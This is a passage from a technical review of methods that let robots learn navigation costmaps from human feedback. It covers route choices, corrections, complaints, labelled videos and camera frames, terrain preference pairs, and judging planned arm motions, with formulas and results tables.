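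### Allowing for inconsistent answers

The 2018 algorithm treats every answer as certain, so one mistake can permanently rule out the true weight. Suppose a person's true λ is 2, but they carelessly send the robot past the stairs when the detour is 14 m. The algorithm then excludes every λ of 4/3 or more, including 2. If later answers contradict the mistake, there may be no weight that fits all the answers.

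A logistic choice model allows for mistakes by making the better route more likely, not certain:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of direct route − cost of detour)))

The slope β sets how reliably people notice a difference in cost. At λ = 2, the direct route costs 16 and the 14 m detour costs 14. With β = 1 per metre, the person chooses the detour with probability 0.88. This probability would fall to 0.5 if the detour were 16 m long, 0.27 at 17 m and 0.02 at 20 m. Mistakes therefore become rarer as the difference in cost between the routes grows.

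Software can use this formula with Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value of λ. Suppose λ = 1 and λ = 2 start out equally likely. At λ = 1, the direct route costs 13, so the person would have only a 27% chance of choosing the 14 m detour. If they choose it, the probability that λ = 2 rises from 50% to 77%. If they choose the direct route, that probability falls to 14%, but later answers can still raise it.

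The slope has to match the units of the cost. If an engineer switches from metres to centimetres and leaves the slope β at 1, the 2 m difference becomes 200, and the model predicts the choice with near certainty. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, object to the exponential model for this reason, and had to tune the slope by hand for each scenario in their own comparisons. They propose assuming a fixed accuracy for people's answers instead. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds of weights that agree with it over weights that don't by nine. This removes the dependence on units, but gives a choice between nearly equal routes as much influence as an obvious one.

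The new method also has the software choose the question that is expected to rule out the most equivalence regions, with likelier regions counting for more. An earlier method chose the question that would remove the largest volume of possible weights. If λ could be anything up to 100, that might mean asking whether it is above or below 50. But a robot that works only in corridors with 14 m and 20 m detours behaves identically at every λ above 10/3, so ruling out the upper half of the range would not change its behavior.

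In 180 trials with simulated users who were right about 90% of the time, the new method found the preferred route within 30 questions in 70% of cases, against 40% for the older one. In a separate test with 20% wrong answers, the figures fell to 42% and 20%. Misjudging the users' accuracy by 10 percentage points made little difference. Low accuracy mattered more, and with 52 rules and 30% wrong answers, the software made little progress in 20 questions. Real people had drawn the rules, but a computer generated the answers and made its mistakes at random. Such mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, unlike errors that people make consistently.

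### Learning from a corrected route

Learning from choices between routes requires someone to draw the zones first. *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) describes a method that doesn't. The software shows one route, and the user redraws the part they dislike or adds points that the robot should pass through. If the user moves a route away from a staircase, the algorithm infers that the new route costs less than the old one, even though nobody has marked the stairs.

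Every cell of the costmap has its own hidden weight, which applies to each metre of travel. A weight above 1 makes the cell a place to avoid, and one below 1 makes it a favoured place. Each type of movement, such as driving straight or turning left, has a second weight of at least 1, which multiplies its duration:

cost of a step = sum over cells (cell weight × length in cell) + movement weight × duration

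The movement weights let users discourage sharp turns, which the paper gives as an example of reducing risk. But these weights apply everywhere on the map, so a penalty on sharp turns affects an open hall as much as a blind corner. To single out one corner, the algorithm has to raise the weights of the cells around it.

A correction gives one inequality, while a map can have thousands of cells, so a huge number of different weights would fit. If the algorithm changed only the cells on the two routes, the planner might respond by moving its route over by one cell, still beside the stairs. The algorithm therefore picks the weights that satisfy all the corrections and minimise

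a × (squared differences between neighbouring cells) + (1 − a) × (squared distances of cell weights from 1)

plus a similar term that keeps the movement weights near 1. The first part spreads a penalty over the surrounding area, and the second limits how much the map changes without evidence. The setting a controls the balance.

The tests used a 2,752-cell map of the Waterloo campus, with 20 simulated corrections per trial and 24 trials per setting. Researchers measured how much more the learned routes cost than the best routes under the simulated user's true weights. With a = 0, which switches off the spreading, the median excess on the trips used for training was 9%. With a = 0.5 it was 1%, but a = 0.99 gave worse results because it made the penalised areas too large. On new trips, the results for a = 0 and a = 0.5 did not clearly differ.

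A second test compared the algorithm with a simple rule that doubles the weight of cells the user's correction removes from the route and halves the weight of cells it adds. On new trips, the median excess was 41% for the simple rule and 7% for the algorithm. When simulated users drew routes that were better than the one shown but not the best possible, the median excess on new trips was 3%, compared with 2% for perfect corrections.

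All of these corrections still improved the route according to the user's true weights. The algorithm does not allow for corrections that make the route worse, and Wilde and colleagues list noisy corrections and a study with real users as future work. Researchers continue to build on the series. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites the original 2018 paper, the user study and the work on corrections.

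### Complaints without reasons

People often react to a robot without comparing routes or drawing better ones. The planner in *Socially-Aware Robot Planning via Bandit Human Feedback* (Luo, Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) receives only "complaint" or "no complaint" from each person. It has no information about where people are or what bothers them.

The planner starts with a route made of 15 points. It shifts the points in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and counts the complaints about each version. From the difference, it estimates how complaints change along that direction:

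estimated slope = n × (complaints after shift − complaints after opposite shift) / (2δ)

where n is the number of coordinates and δ is the size of the shift. The planner then moves the route towards the version with fewer complaints and repeats the process. If both versions draw the same number, the estimated slope is zero and the complaints give no direction. Before people judge a route, model-predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, adjusts it to avoid obstacles and suit the robot's steering.

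In a second version, people also point out which part of the route they dislike, and the planner changes only the points around it. Luo and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated 20-by-20-unit square with two obstacles. Each simulated person complained if the route came within a set distance of them, between 0.3 and 0.7 units.

| People | Updates, complaint only | Updates, with location | Route length, complaint only | Route length, with location |
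|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| 40 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| 60 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 43.9 | 38.0 |

Each update takes two rounds of questions. With 60 people, knowing the location cut the number of updates by more than half. It also cut the number of trials in which the planner found no complaint-free route within 50 updates, from five in 20 to one in 20. The routes were still long. The complaint-only routes among 60 people were about 55% longer than the straight line from start to goal, which is 28.3 units.

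Complaints don't show how long a detour people would accept, because nobody has to weigh the extra distance against the discomfort. The planner also learns a single route, not a costmap, so it would have to collect new complaints for a different start and goal. And it depends on someone being there to object, so a route along the edge of an empty staircase would draw no complaints.

The same research group later combined complaints with satisfaction ratings in *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Planning with Non-Contextual Bandit Feedback* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They simulated 25 people, some of whom complained when the robot came too close, while others gave worse ratings the farther away it stayed. The planner fits a statistical model that predicts people's dissatisfaction with routes it hasn't tried, then tries a route with predicted dissatisfaction that is low or very uncertain. Because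 a route of 20 points has 40 coordinates, a neural network first compresses routes into a few numbers to make the search manageable.

After fewer than 30 rounds of feedback, this method did better than two simpler variants. After 50 rounds, its routes satisfied most of the simulated people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining complaints and poor ratings to a term in the objective that penalizes each unit of route length by τ. With this term, the planner will go up to 1/τ units out of its way to prevent one complaint. The value 1/τ has the same role as the penalty weight λ, but an engineer chooses it and the feedback never changes it.

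### Occasional directions while the robot drives

A person can also steer the robot occasionally with a joystick. But a push to the left could mean either that the goal is on the left or that the person wants the robot to pass an obstacle on that side. *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* (Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that accounts for both explanations together.

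The planner extends the edges of the obstacles into lines that divide the free floor into polygons. A path preference says which neighbouring polygon the robot should enter next from each one. For every combination of goal and preference, the planner calculates the cost of continuing in the direction that the person indicated, and assumes that

P(direction) is proportional to exp(−γ × cost)

With only two possible directions, this reduces to the logistic choice model with slope γ. The planner updates its beliefs only about the goal and the polygon where the robot currently is, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of obstacles. An update took 73.5 ms on a simple map and 38.3 ms on a larger classroom map.

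Peltzer and colleagues simulated trips of up to 30 steps on a small grid and varied the time between directions. A run succeeded only if the robot reached the goal in time and made every move between polygons as the person wanted.

| Method | Direction every step | Every 10 steps | Every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the directions, then stop | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Infer the goal only | 28% | 17% | 16% |
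| Infer goal and path preference | 55% | 41% | 30% |
| Infer both, but follow the person when unsure | 55% | 44% | 34% |

When directions came constantly, simply obeying them worked best. As they became rarer, inferring the path preference helped more, but with only one direction per trip, even the best method failed in about two thirds of runs. The results come from six combinations of start, goal and possible goals, with 50 runs each. The researchers deliberately made the directions noisy and wrote the preferences themselves, such as going around a table anticlockwise.

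Among many small obstacles, the polygons can be so small that the planner treats a general preference for going around a group of desks as an instruction about the next step. The reward for following a preference (15.5) and the penalty for going against it (18) are fixed in advance, so the robot can learn which side of a stairwell a person wants it to pass, but not how long a detour they would accept to keep it clear.

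## Cost maps learned from labelled videos and camera images

When people choose between routes or correct them, the software learns about only one map, so someone has to mark the zones or redraw the routes again for another building. Human labels can instead train a model that links danger to a place's surroundings or appearance. The model can then calculate costs for places that nobody has judged.

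### Labelled videos of a household robot

*PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt that collected its labels over the internet. It showed people short videos of a simulated robot driving through bedrooms and living rooms, and asked them to mark stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The collection had 2,500 trajectories in 122 rooms, which the researchers had rebuilt in 3D from photographs.

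The labels were mainly about disturbance, such as a robot passing between a person and the television. The model covers six activities: walking, watching, interacting, reaching, sitting and working. Each activity has its own cost, which depends on the robot's position relative to the person and, for activities such as watching television, the object. The cost curves have 30 parameters in total, which the software learns from the labels.

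Instead of adding up the costs along a route, PlanIt multiplies them:

cost of a route = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

where c₁ is the cost of the first waypoint. This ranks routes in the same order as a sum of logarithms. If three waypoints cost 2, 3 and 1, the product is 6 and the logarithms add up to 1.79. But a waypoint that costs less than 1 has a negative logarithm. Adding a fourth waypoint at 0.5 would halve the product to 3, so a longer route can cost less than a shorter one. A* would have the same trouble with these costs as with large bonuses. Jain and colleagues gave their costs to a different type of planner, which builds a tree of random movements.

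People marked a stretch as bad without giving a reason, and there could be several. The robot might be crossing one person's view of the television while passing close behind another person's chair. The software therefore has to infer the reason, which it does by alternating between two steps. It first divides the blame for each bad waypoint among the activities in the room:

share of an activity is proportional to (how often it is the cause) × (its current cost at that waypoint)

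If watching and sitting are equally common causes and their current costs are 0.6 and 0.2, watching gets 75% of the blame. The software then refits each activity's cost curves using these shares as weights, and repeats both steps. This calculation uses only the stretches that people marked as bad.

To test the result, Jain and colleagues gave each trajectory the score of its worst stretch. They then took pairs of trajectories with different scores and counted how often each method put the pair in the wrong order.

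| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random costs | 52% | 48% |
| Keep as far from objects as possible | 46% | 42% |
| Count interruptions, using experts' rules | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type | 27% | 17% |

Distance from objects predicted people's judgements only slightly better than chance. The experts' rules did much better. PlanIt's best results beat those rules by 3 and 6 percentage points, about the size of the standard errors. The labels may therefore have added little to what an expert could write down for six familiar activities.

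On a real PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, the learned costs kept the robot from blocking the view of someone watching football. PlanIt came closest to addressing physical danger in a separate test that used videos of a robot handling a knife. The model learned that people want the blade pointed away from them and kept far from their faces. This test concerned arm movement, not a route across a floor.

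### Five questions about a camera frame

PlanIt needs a list of the people, objects and activities in a room before it can calculate a cost. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) does not need this list. Its model takes a colour image from the robot's camera and scores possible actions, each combining a forward speed v with a turning rate ω.

Most of the images came from SCAND, a public collection of drives in which people steered robots by remote control around the University of Texas campus in Austin. The researchers annotated about 107,000 frames from 25 of its 139 scenes. Nearly all SCAND drives were successful, so they contain few examples of what to avoid. To balance them, the team recorded another 116 scenes, totalling about 33,000 frames, with a legged robot. About 100 of these scenes are short clips that stop while the robot is heading for a collision or another unsafe outcome.

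Annotators answer five yes/no questions about each frame. Four are about whether the robot can turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up. The fifth is whether it is "in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally", so a yes could mean that it is about to hit a wall or just driving clumsily. As they step through the video, annotators only need to enter new answers when something changes.

The software then scores 25 actions, a grid of five speeds and five turning rates, around a reference action (v\*, ω\*). Normally, the reference is what the human driver did. If the annotator reports danger, the software substitutes a corrective action, typically a lower speed and a sharp turn. Each action gets a probability that falls with its distance from the reference:

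P(v, ω) = P(v) × P(ω)

P(ω) is proportional to exp(−|ω − ω\*| / τ)

P(v) has the same form. The temperature τ sets how quickly the probability falls, and the software adjusts it so that a direction the annotator favours gets at least 95% of the probability. The published formula treats left and right alike, so the software presumably uses a separate τ for each side.

The danger answer enters in the next step, when the software multiplies each probability by a factor:

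factor = 1 + n, if the annotator reports no danger

factor = −1 / (1 + n), if the annotator reports danger

where n is the number of yes answers to the other four questions. Suppose that the reference action is a hard left, n is 2 and τ equals one step on the grid. Leaving speed aside, the scores are:

| Action | Probability | Score without danger | Score with danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left (reference) | 0.636 | 1.91 | −0.212 |
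| Left | 0.234 | 0.70 | −0.078 |
| Straight on | 0.086 | 0.26 | −0.029 |
| Right | 0.032 | 0.10 | −0.011 |
| Hard right | 0.012 | 0.04 | −0.004 |

A danger answer makes every score negative, which also reverses their order, so the corrective action, which the robot should learn, gets the lowest score. Seneviratne and colleagues write that the reference action always ranks highest. But if the software ranks the other actions by score, a hard right comes second and an ordinary left, the nearest alternative to the correction, comes last. Ranking them by probability would avoid this, and the negative scores would then only mark the whole situation as bad. It is unclear from the published description which ranking the software uses.

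### From rankings to a reward

A neural network learns to predict a reward for each action by fitting these rankings. Its main training rule uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best action out of all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage,

P(choosing action i) = exp(rᵢ) / sum of exp(r) over the actions that remain

where r is the predicted reward. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these probabilities, and the Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of that product.

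Suppose the ranking is left, straight on, right, and the network predicts rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of choosing left first is 0.67, and the probability of then choosing straight on over right is 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. If the network had predicted 0, 1 and 2 instead, the ranking's probability would be 0.02 and the loss 3.7. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. With only two actions, the formula becomes the logistic choice model. One ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 pairwise comparisons.

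Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change any of these probabilities. The Plackett-Luce loss can therefore teach the network which way to turn near a hazard, but not that being near the hazard is bad. An additional loss term with a small weight pulls the rewards towards the scores, including the negative ones from dangerous frames. This term matters for training a driving policy on the rewards, because the policy has to learn to avoid situations where every action is bad, but a planner that only compares actions from the same image doesn't need it.

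Another term, with a much larger weight, pushes the network to keep differences in reward proportional to differences between actions, so it penalises giving similar actions very different rewards. Near the top of a staircase, a slight change in steering can turn a safe pass into a fall, and this term would make it harder for the network to learn such a sharp boundary.

To evaluate an action, HALO projects the action's path onto the camera image, marking the strip of ground the robot would cross. A small network uses this strip to set the weight of each of 256 image patches. A pre-trained vision model, DINOv2, provides a description of each patch. HALO thus learns a cost for the ground in view, but it calculates that cost separately for each action and doesn't store it on a map.

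### HALO on a real robot

Seneviratne and colleagues used the learned reward in two ways. One was to subtract it from the cost in a planner:

cost of an action = (distance to goal, heading and smoothness terms) − w × learned reward

They used the dynamic window approach (DWA), though they describe it as MPC, a closely related method. Five times a second, the planner simulates different speeds and turning rates one second ahead and picks the combination with the lowest cost. They left out DWA's usual obstacle term, so the planner relied on the learned reward alone to avoid obstacles.

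The researchers chose the weight w = 1/5 themselves. They could not derive it from the annotators' answers, because those showed which movements were possible but not how long a detour was worth taking to avoid a hazard.

The other use was to train a policy, a network that maps the camera image and the goal directly to an action. The training method, implicit Q-learning, learns only from recorded drives, without new trial and error. For comparison, the researchers trained a second policy the same way, but with a handwritten reward based on the distance to obstacles measured by lidar. They tested every method on a Clearpath Husky, with ten runs per method in each place. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

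| Method | Outdoors, with a crosswalk | Outdoors, in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA with lidar | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| DWA with HALO's reward | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| VANP, an earlier camera-based method | 60% | 60% | not reported |
| Policy trained on the hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Policy trained on HALO's reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The hallway is the most relevant test for hazards that sensors miss. Lidar did not detect the glass, and the standard planner's runs ended after covering, on average, only about a fifth of the length of the human driver's route. With HALO's reward, the same planner succeeded in four out of ten runs, and the policy in eight. Some of that improvement must come from using a camera instead of lidar. VANP, a camera-based method trained without the annotators' answers, would have helped to separate the camera's contribution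 from theirs, but the published hallway results don't include it.

Outdoors, the planner did slightly worse with HALO's reward than with lidar. Seneviratne and colleagues point out that with HALO's reward it behaved more like a person, using the crosswalk and leaving pedestrians plenty of room. They measured this with the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between the robot's path and a human driver's when both are followed from start to finish. HALO's reward reduced the gap from 1.68 m to 0.89 m on the crosswalk route but increased it from 0.68 m to 1.57 m in low light. They never tested lidar and the learned reward together, so their results don't show whether the combination would work better.

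The paper's summary claims an improvement in success rate of at least 33.3% over earlier vision-based methods, which matches the rise from six successful runs to eight on the crosswalk route. The training method made a larger difference. A policy trained on the same HALO reward with another method, TD3-BC, succeeded in only one of ten runs on the crosswalk route and one of ten in the hallway.

HALO's failures are closely related to its lack of a map. The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, lost sight of it and then turned back into it. It also misjudged its own width, because the training data came from robots of different sizes, and had particular trouble where there was little room to turn. Sharp corners combine both problems, because the inside edge leaves the camera's view while the robot is still passing it. A costmap would still record that edge after it left view. Changes in lighting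 also caused collisions with obstacles that the robot had avoided before, and the researchers often could not tell why a run had failed.

*CHOP* (2026) replaces the yes/no questions with direct comparisons. Annotators see a camera image showing the path the robot took and several others it could have taken, and choose between two paths at a time. *CHOP* uses more than 1.1 million of these comparisons to adjust existing camera-based navigation policies. Unlike a recorded drive, the comparisons also cover paths the driver rejected or never considered.

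### Preferences between patches of ground

Changing what HALO avoids requires collecting new labels and retraining the network. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the preferences as an input to its network, so an operator can change them immediately.

The operator supplies three pairs of small image patches, each with the preferred ground first, such as concrete before grass. The network takes these pairs and a bird's-eye image of the robot's surroundings, which software produces from the camera's view, and returns a costmap of the same area. Because the operator shows examples of surfaces instead of naming them, this also works for surfaces that a standard terrain classifier has no label for.

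The network learns to do this from examples that already contain the right answer. Each example starts with a complete ranking of terrain types, which determines their costs:

cost of the terrain in place l = (l − 1) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of types. With the ranking concrete, pebbles, grass, loose marble, bushes, the costs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The software colours in an image of the campus with these costs and picks three pairs that agree with the ranking. The network has to reproduce the coloured costmap from the image and the pairs alone. Five terrain types already allow 720 different sequences of three pairs, and each type has about 800 patches to draw from, so some 950 images are enough to generate a huge number of examples.

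Training has three phases. In the first, the rankings follow an order that the lead researcher considered realistic, partly for safety (a wheeled robot can have trouble on loose marble) and partly for courtesy (robots should keep off lawns). The second phase adds random rankings so that the network learns to follow the pairs even when they contradict this order. The third replaces some of the terrain in the images with artificial textures. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of each phase by planning routes with A\* on aerial maps and measuring how much of each route crossed high-cost terrain.

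| Training so far | Familiar maps, realistic order | Familiar maps, reversed order | New maps, realistic order | New maps, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic rankings | 2.3% | 60.5% | 32.2% | 62.1% |
| Plus random rankings | 10.6% | 8.2% | 28.4% | 46.2% |
| Plus artificial textures | 4.9% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 12.3% |

After the first phase of training, the network's output changed little when an operator reversed the usual ranking. The full training fixed this, but it doubled the share of high-cost terrain on familiar maps with the realistic ranking. This flexibility is also a safety drawback, because a network that follows any ranking will follow a mistaken one, even if it contradicts what the network learned in the first phase.

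The pairs also have to show terrain from the map where the robot will drive. On new maps, 10% of the route crossed high-cost ground when they did and 44% when they showed other terrain, compared with 2% for routes planned with the true costs. STERLING, an earlier method that has to retrain part of its model for each new set of preferences, reached 27%. If an operator doesn't think of a hazard, or has no picture of it, the network's general knowledge therefore gives little protection in an unfamiliar place.

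Mao and colleagues also tested PACER on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, at four places on the Austin campus. In 19 of 20 runs, the robot reached the goal without help and without crossing undesirable ground. It succeeded in 12 runs with the terrain classifier that had supplied PACER's training labels, and in 6 with STERLING. STERLING gives each patch a single cost, even if the patch is half pavement and half grass, and the robot often drove over the edge of the grass. A costmap with a separate value for each pixel can follow the border more closely, which would matter even more if the border were a drop.

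But PACER cannot detect a drop, because the software that creates its bird's-eye view assumes flat ground and the network has no depth data. Mao and colleagues report that the robot failed to avoid concrete kerbs because concrete was a preferred surface. A concrete staircase could get a low cost for the same reason. The off-road costmap from the 2026 study near lakes and quarries avoided this problem by including height and slope from aerial lidar.

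Three pairs is very little input compared with what other methods of learning terrain costs need. In a master's thesis, Velagapudi had people choose between two complete trajectories. After each choice, the software selected the next question and updated a weight for each type of terrain. The method needed an average of 22.8 questions with human users and 55.7 with a simulated user. PACER can work with fewer comparisons because its training has already covered many rankings. However, it also learns less from the operator, because a pair of patches shows which terrain is better but not how much better.

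### How much worse is grass than concrete?

That difference determines which route the robot takes. Suppose it can cross 10 m of grass or follow a concrete path for 14 m. People who mildly dislike driving on grass would rank concrete first, and so would people who would accept almost any detour to avoid grass. PACER's training formula would treat both groups alike. If grass and concrete were the only types of terrain, it would always set the two costs at 0 and 1.

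Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, therefore let the operator attach a strength α to each pair, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the strongest possible preference). Their system, SPACER, treats (1 + α) / 2 as the probability that the second terrain has the higher cost. It connects this probability to the costs through the logistic choice model with a slope of 1, which gives

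cost of second terrain − cost of first terrain = ln((1 + α) / (1 − α))

Suppose that a metre of concrete costs 1 and that the planner adds this difference to the cost of each metre of grass.

| Strength α | Difference in cost per metre | 10 m of grass | 14 m of concrete | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | grass |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 14 | grass |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 16.2 | 14 | concrete |
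| 0.46 | 0.99 | 19.9 | 14 | concrete |

At α = 1, the formula gives an infinite cost difference, which would amount to a hard constraint. But SPACER's training keeps costs between 0 and 1, so the penalty stays finite, and the robot may still cross a dangerous surface even if the operator sets α to 1 for it. The formula cannot hold exactly for α above about 0.46, where the difference reaches 1.

The formula also uses one number, α, for both how certain a person is of a preference and how strong that preference is. Mao and colleagues describe α as an expression of certainty, but the software converts it into a difference in cost. A person can be certain that concrete is better than grass and still think the difference is small. If they report complete certainty, the planner will take long detours to avoid grass, even though they hardly mind it.

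SPACER accepts any number of pairs, which the operator can create by clicking on parts of an image. An image encoder from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, converts the patches and the bird's-eye view into a compact numerical form. The strength enters as a mixture of two learned vectors:

α × (vector for a strong preference) + (1 − α) × (vector for no preference)

A second network combines all this information, and Stable Diffusion's decoder turns the result into a costmap. Only the second network needs training. One part of its loss compares the cost difference for each pair with the formula above, and the other compares the whole costmap with the correct one. On images from new places, the average error was 0.121 with both parts and 0.146 with the costmap part alone.

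The software filled random shapes with 12 terrain textures, gave each a random cost and calculated the strengths from those costs, so this training used no human preferences. A version trained on images from real robot drives did only slightly better, with an average error of 0.116.

On 860 images from RELLIS-3D, an off-road collection, SPACER's costs were off by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, depending on the ranking, and PACER's by 0.14 to 0.17. These averages barely reflect errors on small hazards, because 68% of the labelled area was grass and only 5% was mud. With one of the rankings, SPACER's error was 0.07 on grass but 0.22 on mud. A kerb or the top of a staircase would take up even less of the picture, so a network could get its cost badly wrong with almost no effect on the average.

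Mao and colleagues then planned routes with A\* on seven aerial maps and measured regret, which is how much a route's true cost exceeds that of the best route. They included two methods based on ClipSeg, a model that finds the parts of an image that match a word. Both methods were given the exact cost of every named terrain, so they had more information than SPACER. One blended the costs of all the words that might match a place, while the other used only the cost of the best match.

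| Map | SPACER | PACER | ClipSeg, blended | ClipSeg, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 9.55 | 12.78 | 9.56 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 5.81 | 6.23 | 8.13 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.82 | 3.83 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 4.46 | 33.52 | 40.66 |
| 5 | 25.50 | 6.80 | 13.29 | 71.58 |
| 6 | 16.19 | 7.71 | 302.44 | 241.27 |
| 7 | 7.46 | 71.67 | 60.15 | 63.43 |

SPACER had the lowest regret on five maps. On maps 5 and 6, PACER beat SPACER even though PACER had no information about strength. Mao and colleagues attribute this to peculiarities of the maps or to chance in the training. Without map 7, PACER's average regret would be 6.2 and SPACER's 8.1, so adding strengths helps less consistently than the count of five maps suggests. The ClipSeg methods did worst where terrain didn't look the way its name suggests, such as vegetation that wasn't green. The same weakness could affect the systems covered below, in which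 a language model writes costs for named objects.

Before each comparison, the researchers also rescaled the predicted costs so that the lowest and highest matched the true values. A real operator wouldn't have those true values, and SPACER's costs are only correct relative to one another, so someone would still have to set the penalty weight λ. If they set it too low, the robot in the earlier example would take the shortcut across the grass at every strength.

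In the PACER paper, Mao and colleagues ran the planning tests entirely on aerial maps, without a robot, and defined the preferences themselves. For future work, they propose studying how easily people can express their preferences in this form.

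## People judge a planned motion before the robot carries it out

Recordings of safe drives contain few accidents, and filming a robot falling down a staircase would mean wrecking the robot. People can instead judge a motion before the robot carries it out. BLIND, which researchers at Rice University published in 2022, shows a person the motion that a robot arm is about to make. ReQueST, which dates from 2020, shows people video clips of motions that have happened only in a learned simulator. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI extended it to 3D environments in 2022.

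### Criticising an arm's plan

*Human-Guided Motion Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Quintero-Peña, Chamzas and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks in which a Fetch robot faces hidden hazards. In the Box task, the arm has to reach into a box and grasp an object. The depth camera sees only part of the box, so a standard planner treats the hidden sides as free space and plans a motion through them. In the Stove task, the arm carries an object from a dishwasher to a sink. The robot has a complete map of the kitchen but cannot sense the heat above the stove.

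Planning for an arm is harder than planning on a floor because each posture is a combination of joint angles. With seven joints and 100 positions per joint, there are 10¹⁴ postures. BLIND (short for "Bayesian Learning IN the Dark") searches a much smaller graph:

1. A standard planner solves a few sample problems with the incomplete map, 7 for the Box task and 10 for the Stove task. The software cuts these motions into waypoints and links each waypoint to the next one in time on every sample motion. It then adds the start and goal of the current task.
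2. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the path with the highest total reward. Unlike Dijkstra's algorithm, it can handle steps with negative costs.
3. A second planner turns this path into a full arm motion. It keeps changes in the joint angles small, makes the gripper pass through the path's waypoints and keeps the whole arm clear of known obstacles.
4. A person watches a preview and either accepts the motion or marks each segment as good or bad.
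5. If the person rejects the motion, the software updates the reward function and returns to step 2. In the experiments, a run counted as a failure if it needed criticism of more than 20 motions.

### From criticism to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, software looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour or people's judgements of it. Many reward functions usually fit the same evidence. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns each one a probability and updates these probabilities as more evidence arrives.

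BLIND assumes that

P(segment is good) is proportional to exp(α × Q)

P(segment is bad) = 1 − P(segment is good)

where Q is the total reward from that segment onwards if the arm continues in the best possible way, and α sets how closely people's labels follow Q. To score a reward function, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the labels by the reward function's prior probability.

Suppose the arm can move over the stove or around it, and α is 1. One reward function ignores heat and gives Q = −2 over the stove and −4 around it. A second subtracts 4 for the heat, so Q over the stove is −6. With only these two options, the formula becomes the logistic choice model. A person would call the segment over the stove good with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.12 under the second. If both reward functions start out equally likely and the person marks the segment as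 bad, the probability of the second rises from 50% to 88%.

BLIND samples possible reward functions because there are too many to check them all. It makes small random changes to the weights and spends more time on weights that explain the labels well.

In the experiments, the reward was a weighted sum of the gripper's coordinates and, for the Box task, a term for whether the segment lay in a region the robot could not observe. Taken literally, a weighted sum of coordinates rises or falls steadily in any direction, so it can give the left side of a kitchen a lower reward than the right, but it cannot give one spot a lower reward than the space on both sides of it. The features also describe only the gripper, so if the elbow hits the box, the software can only attribute the collision to the gripper's position.

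### How well BLIND worked

The researchers created 20 variations of each task by moving the box or the kitchen up to 10 cm and changing details such as the box's angle or how far the doors were open. They ran each variation five times. A collision checker with the complete map supplied the labels in place of a person.

| Method | Box: motions shown | Box: success | Stove: motions shown | Stove: success |
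|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND | 2.6 | 90% | 6.9 | 72% |
| BLIND with a fixed penalty on bad segments | 4.2 | 84% | 9.3 | 60% |
| BLIND with a grid instead of its graph | 5.3 | 76% | 8.2 | 65% |
| Earlier criticism-based method, extended to arms | 6.9 | 70% | 12.2 | 55% |
| BLIND with random rewards | 15.2 | 43% | 18.9 | 21% |
| Standard planner without feedback | none | 46% | none | 22% |

Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from adding a fixed penalty to every segment marked as bad, which raised the success rate by 38 percentage points in both tasks. Using Bayesian inference to infer a reward function added another 6 points in the Box task and 12 in the Stove task, and reduced the number of motions the judge had to check.

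These figures are for a judge who knows the whole scene and never makes a mistake, yet 28% of the Stove runs still failed. When a run fails, the robot has no approved motion, which is inconvenient but safe. The robot carries out an unsafe motion only if the judge accepts it, which a real person might do if they can't see the hazard either. Quintero-Peña and colleagues demonstrated BLIND on a physical robot with one of themselves as the judge, and left a study with other users for later.

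### Using the same loop near stairs

Nobody tested BLIND on a mobile robot's route across a floor, but parts of it would be simpler there. The map cells already form a graph, so the robot wouldn't need sample motions or the second planner. A person could look at the planned route on a map and mark the 3 m beside an open staircase as bad, and the planner could then replan with a hazard penalty on those cells. The reward function would need a separate term for each cell or for the distance to a marked place, because a weighted sum of coordinates can't single out a stairwell in the middle of a hall.

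Judging a delivery route would be harder for the person than judging an arm's motion, because the arm's whole motion may fit into one view, while a route can cross several rooms and pass a staircase that the person has never seen. Like complaints, good and bad labels don't show how long a detour is worth taking. If the person rejects every route past the stairs, they in effect forbid that stretch, whatever finite weight the software learns.

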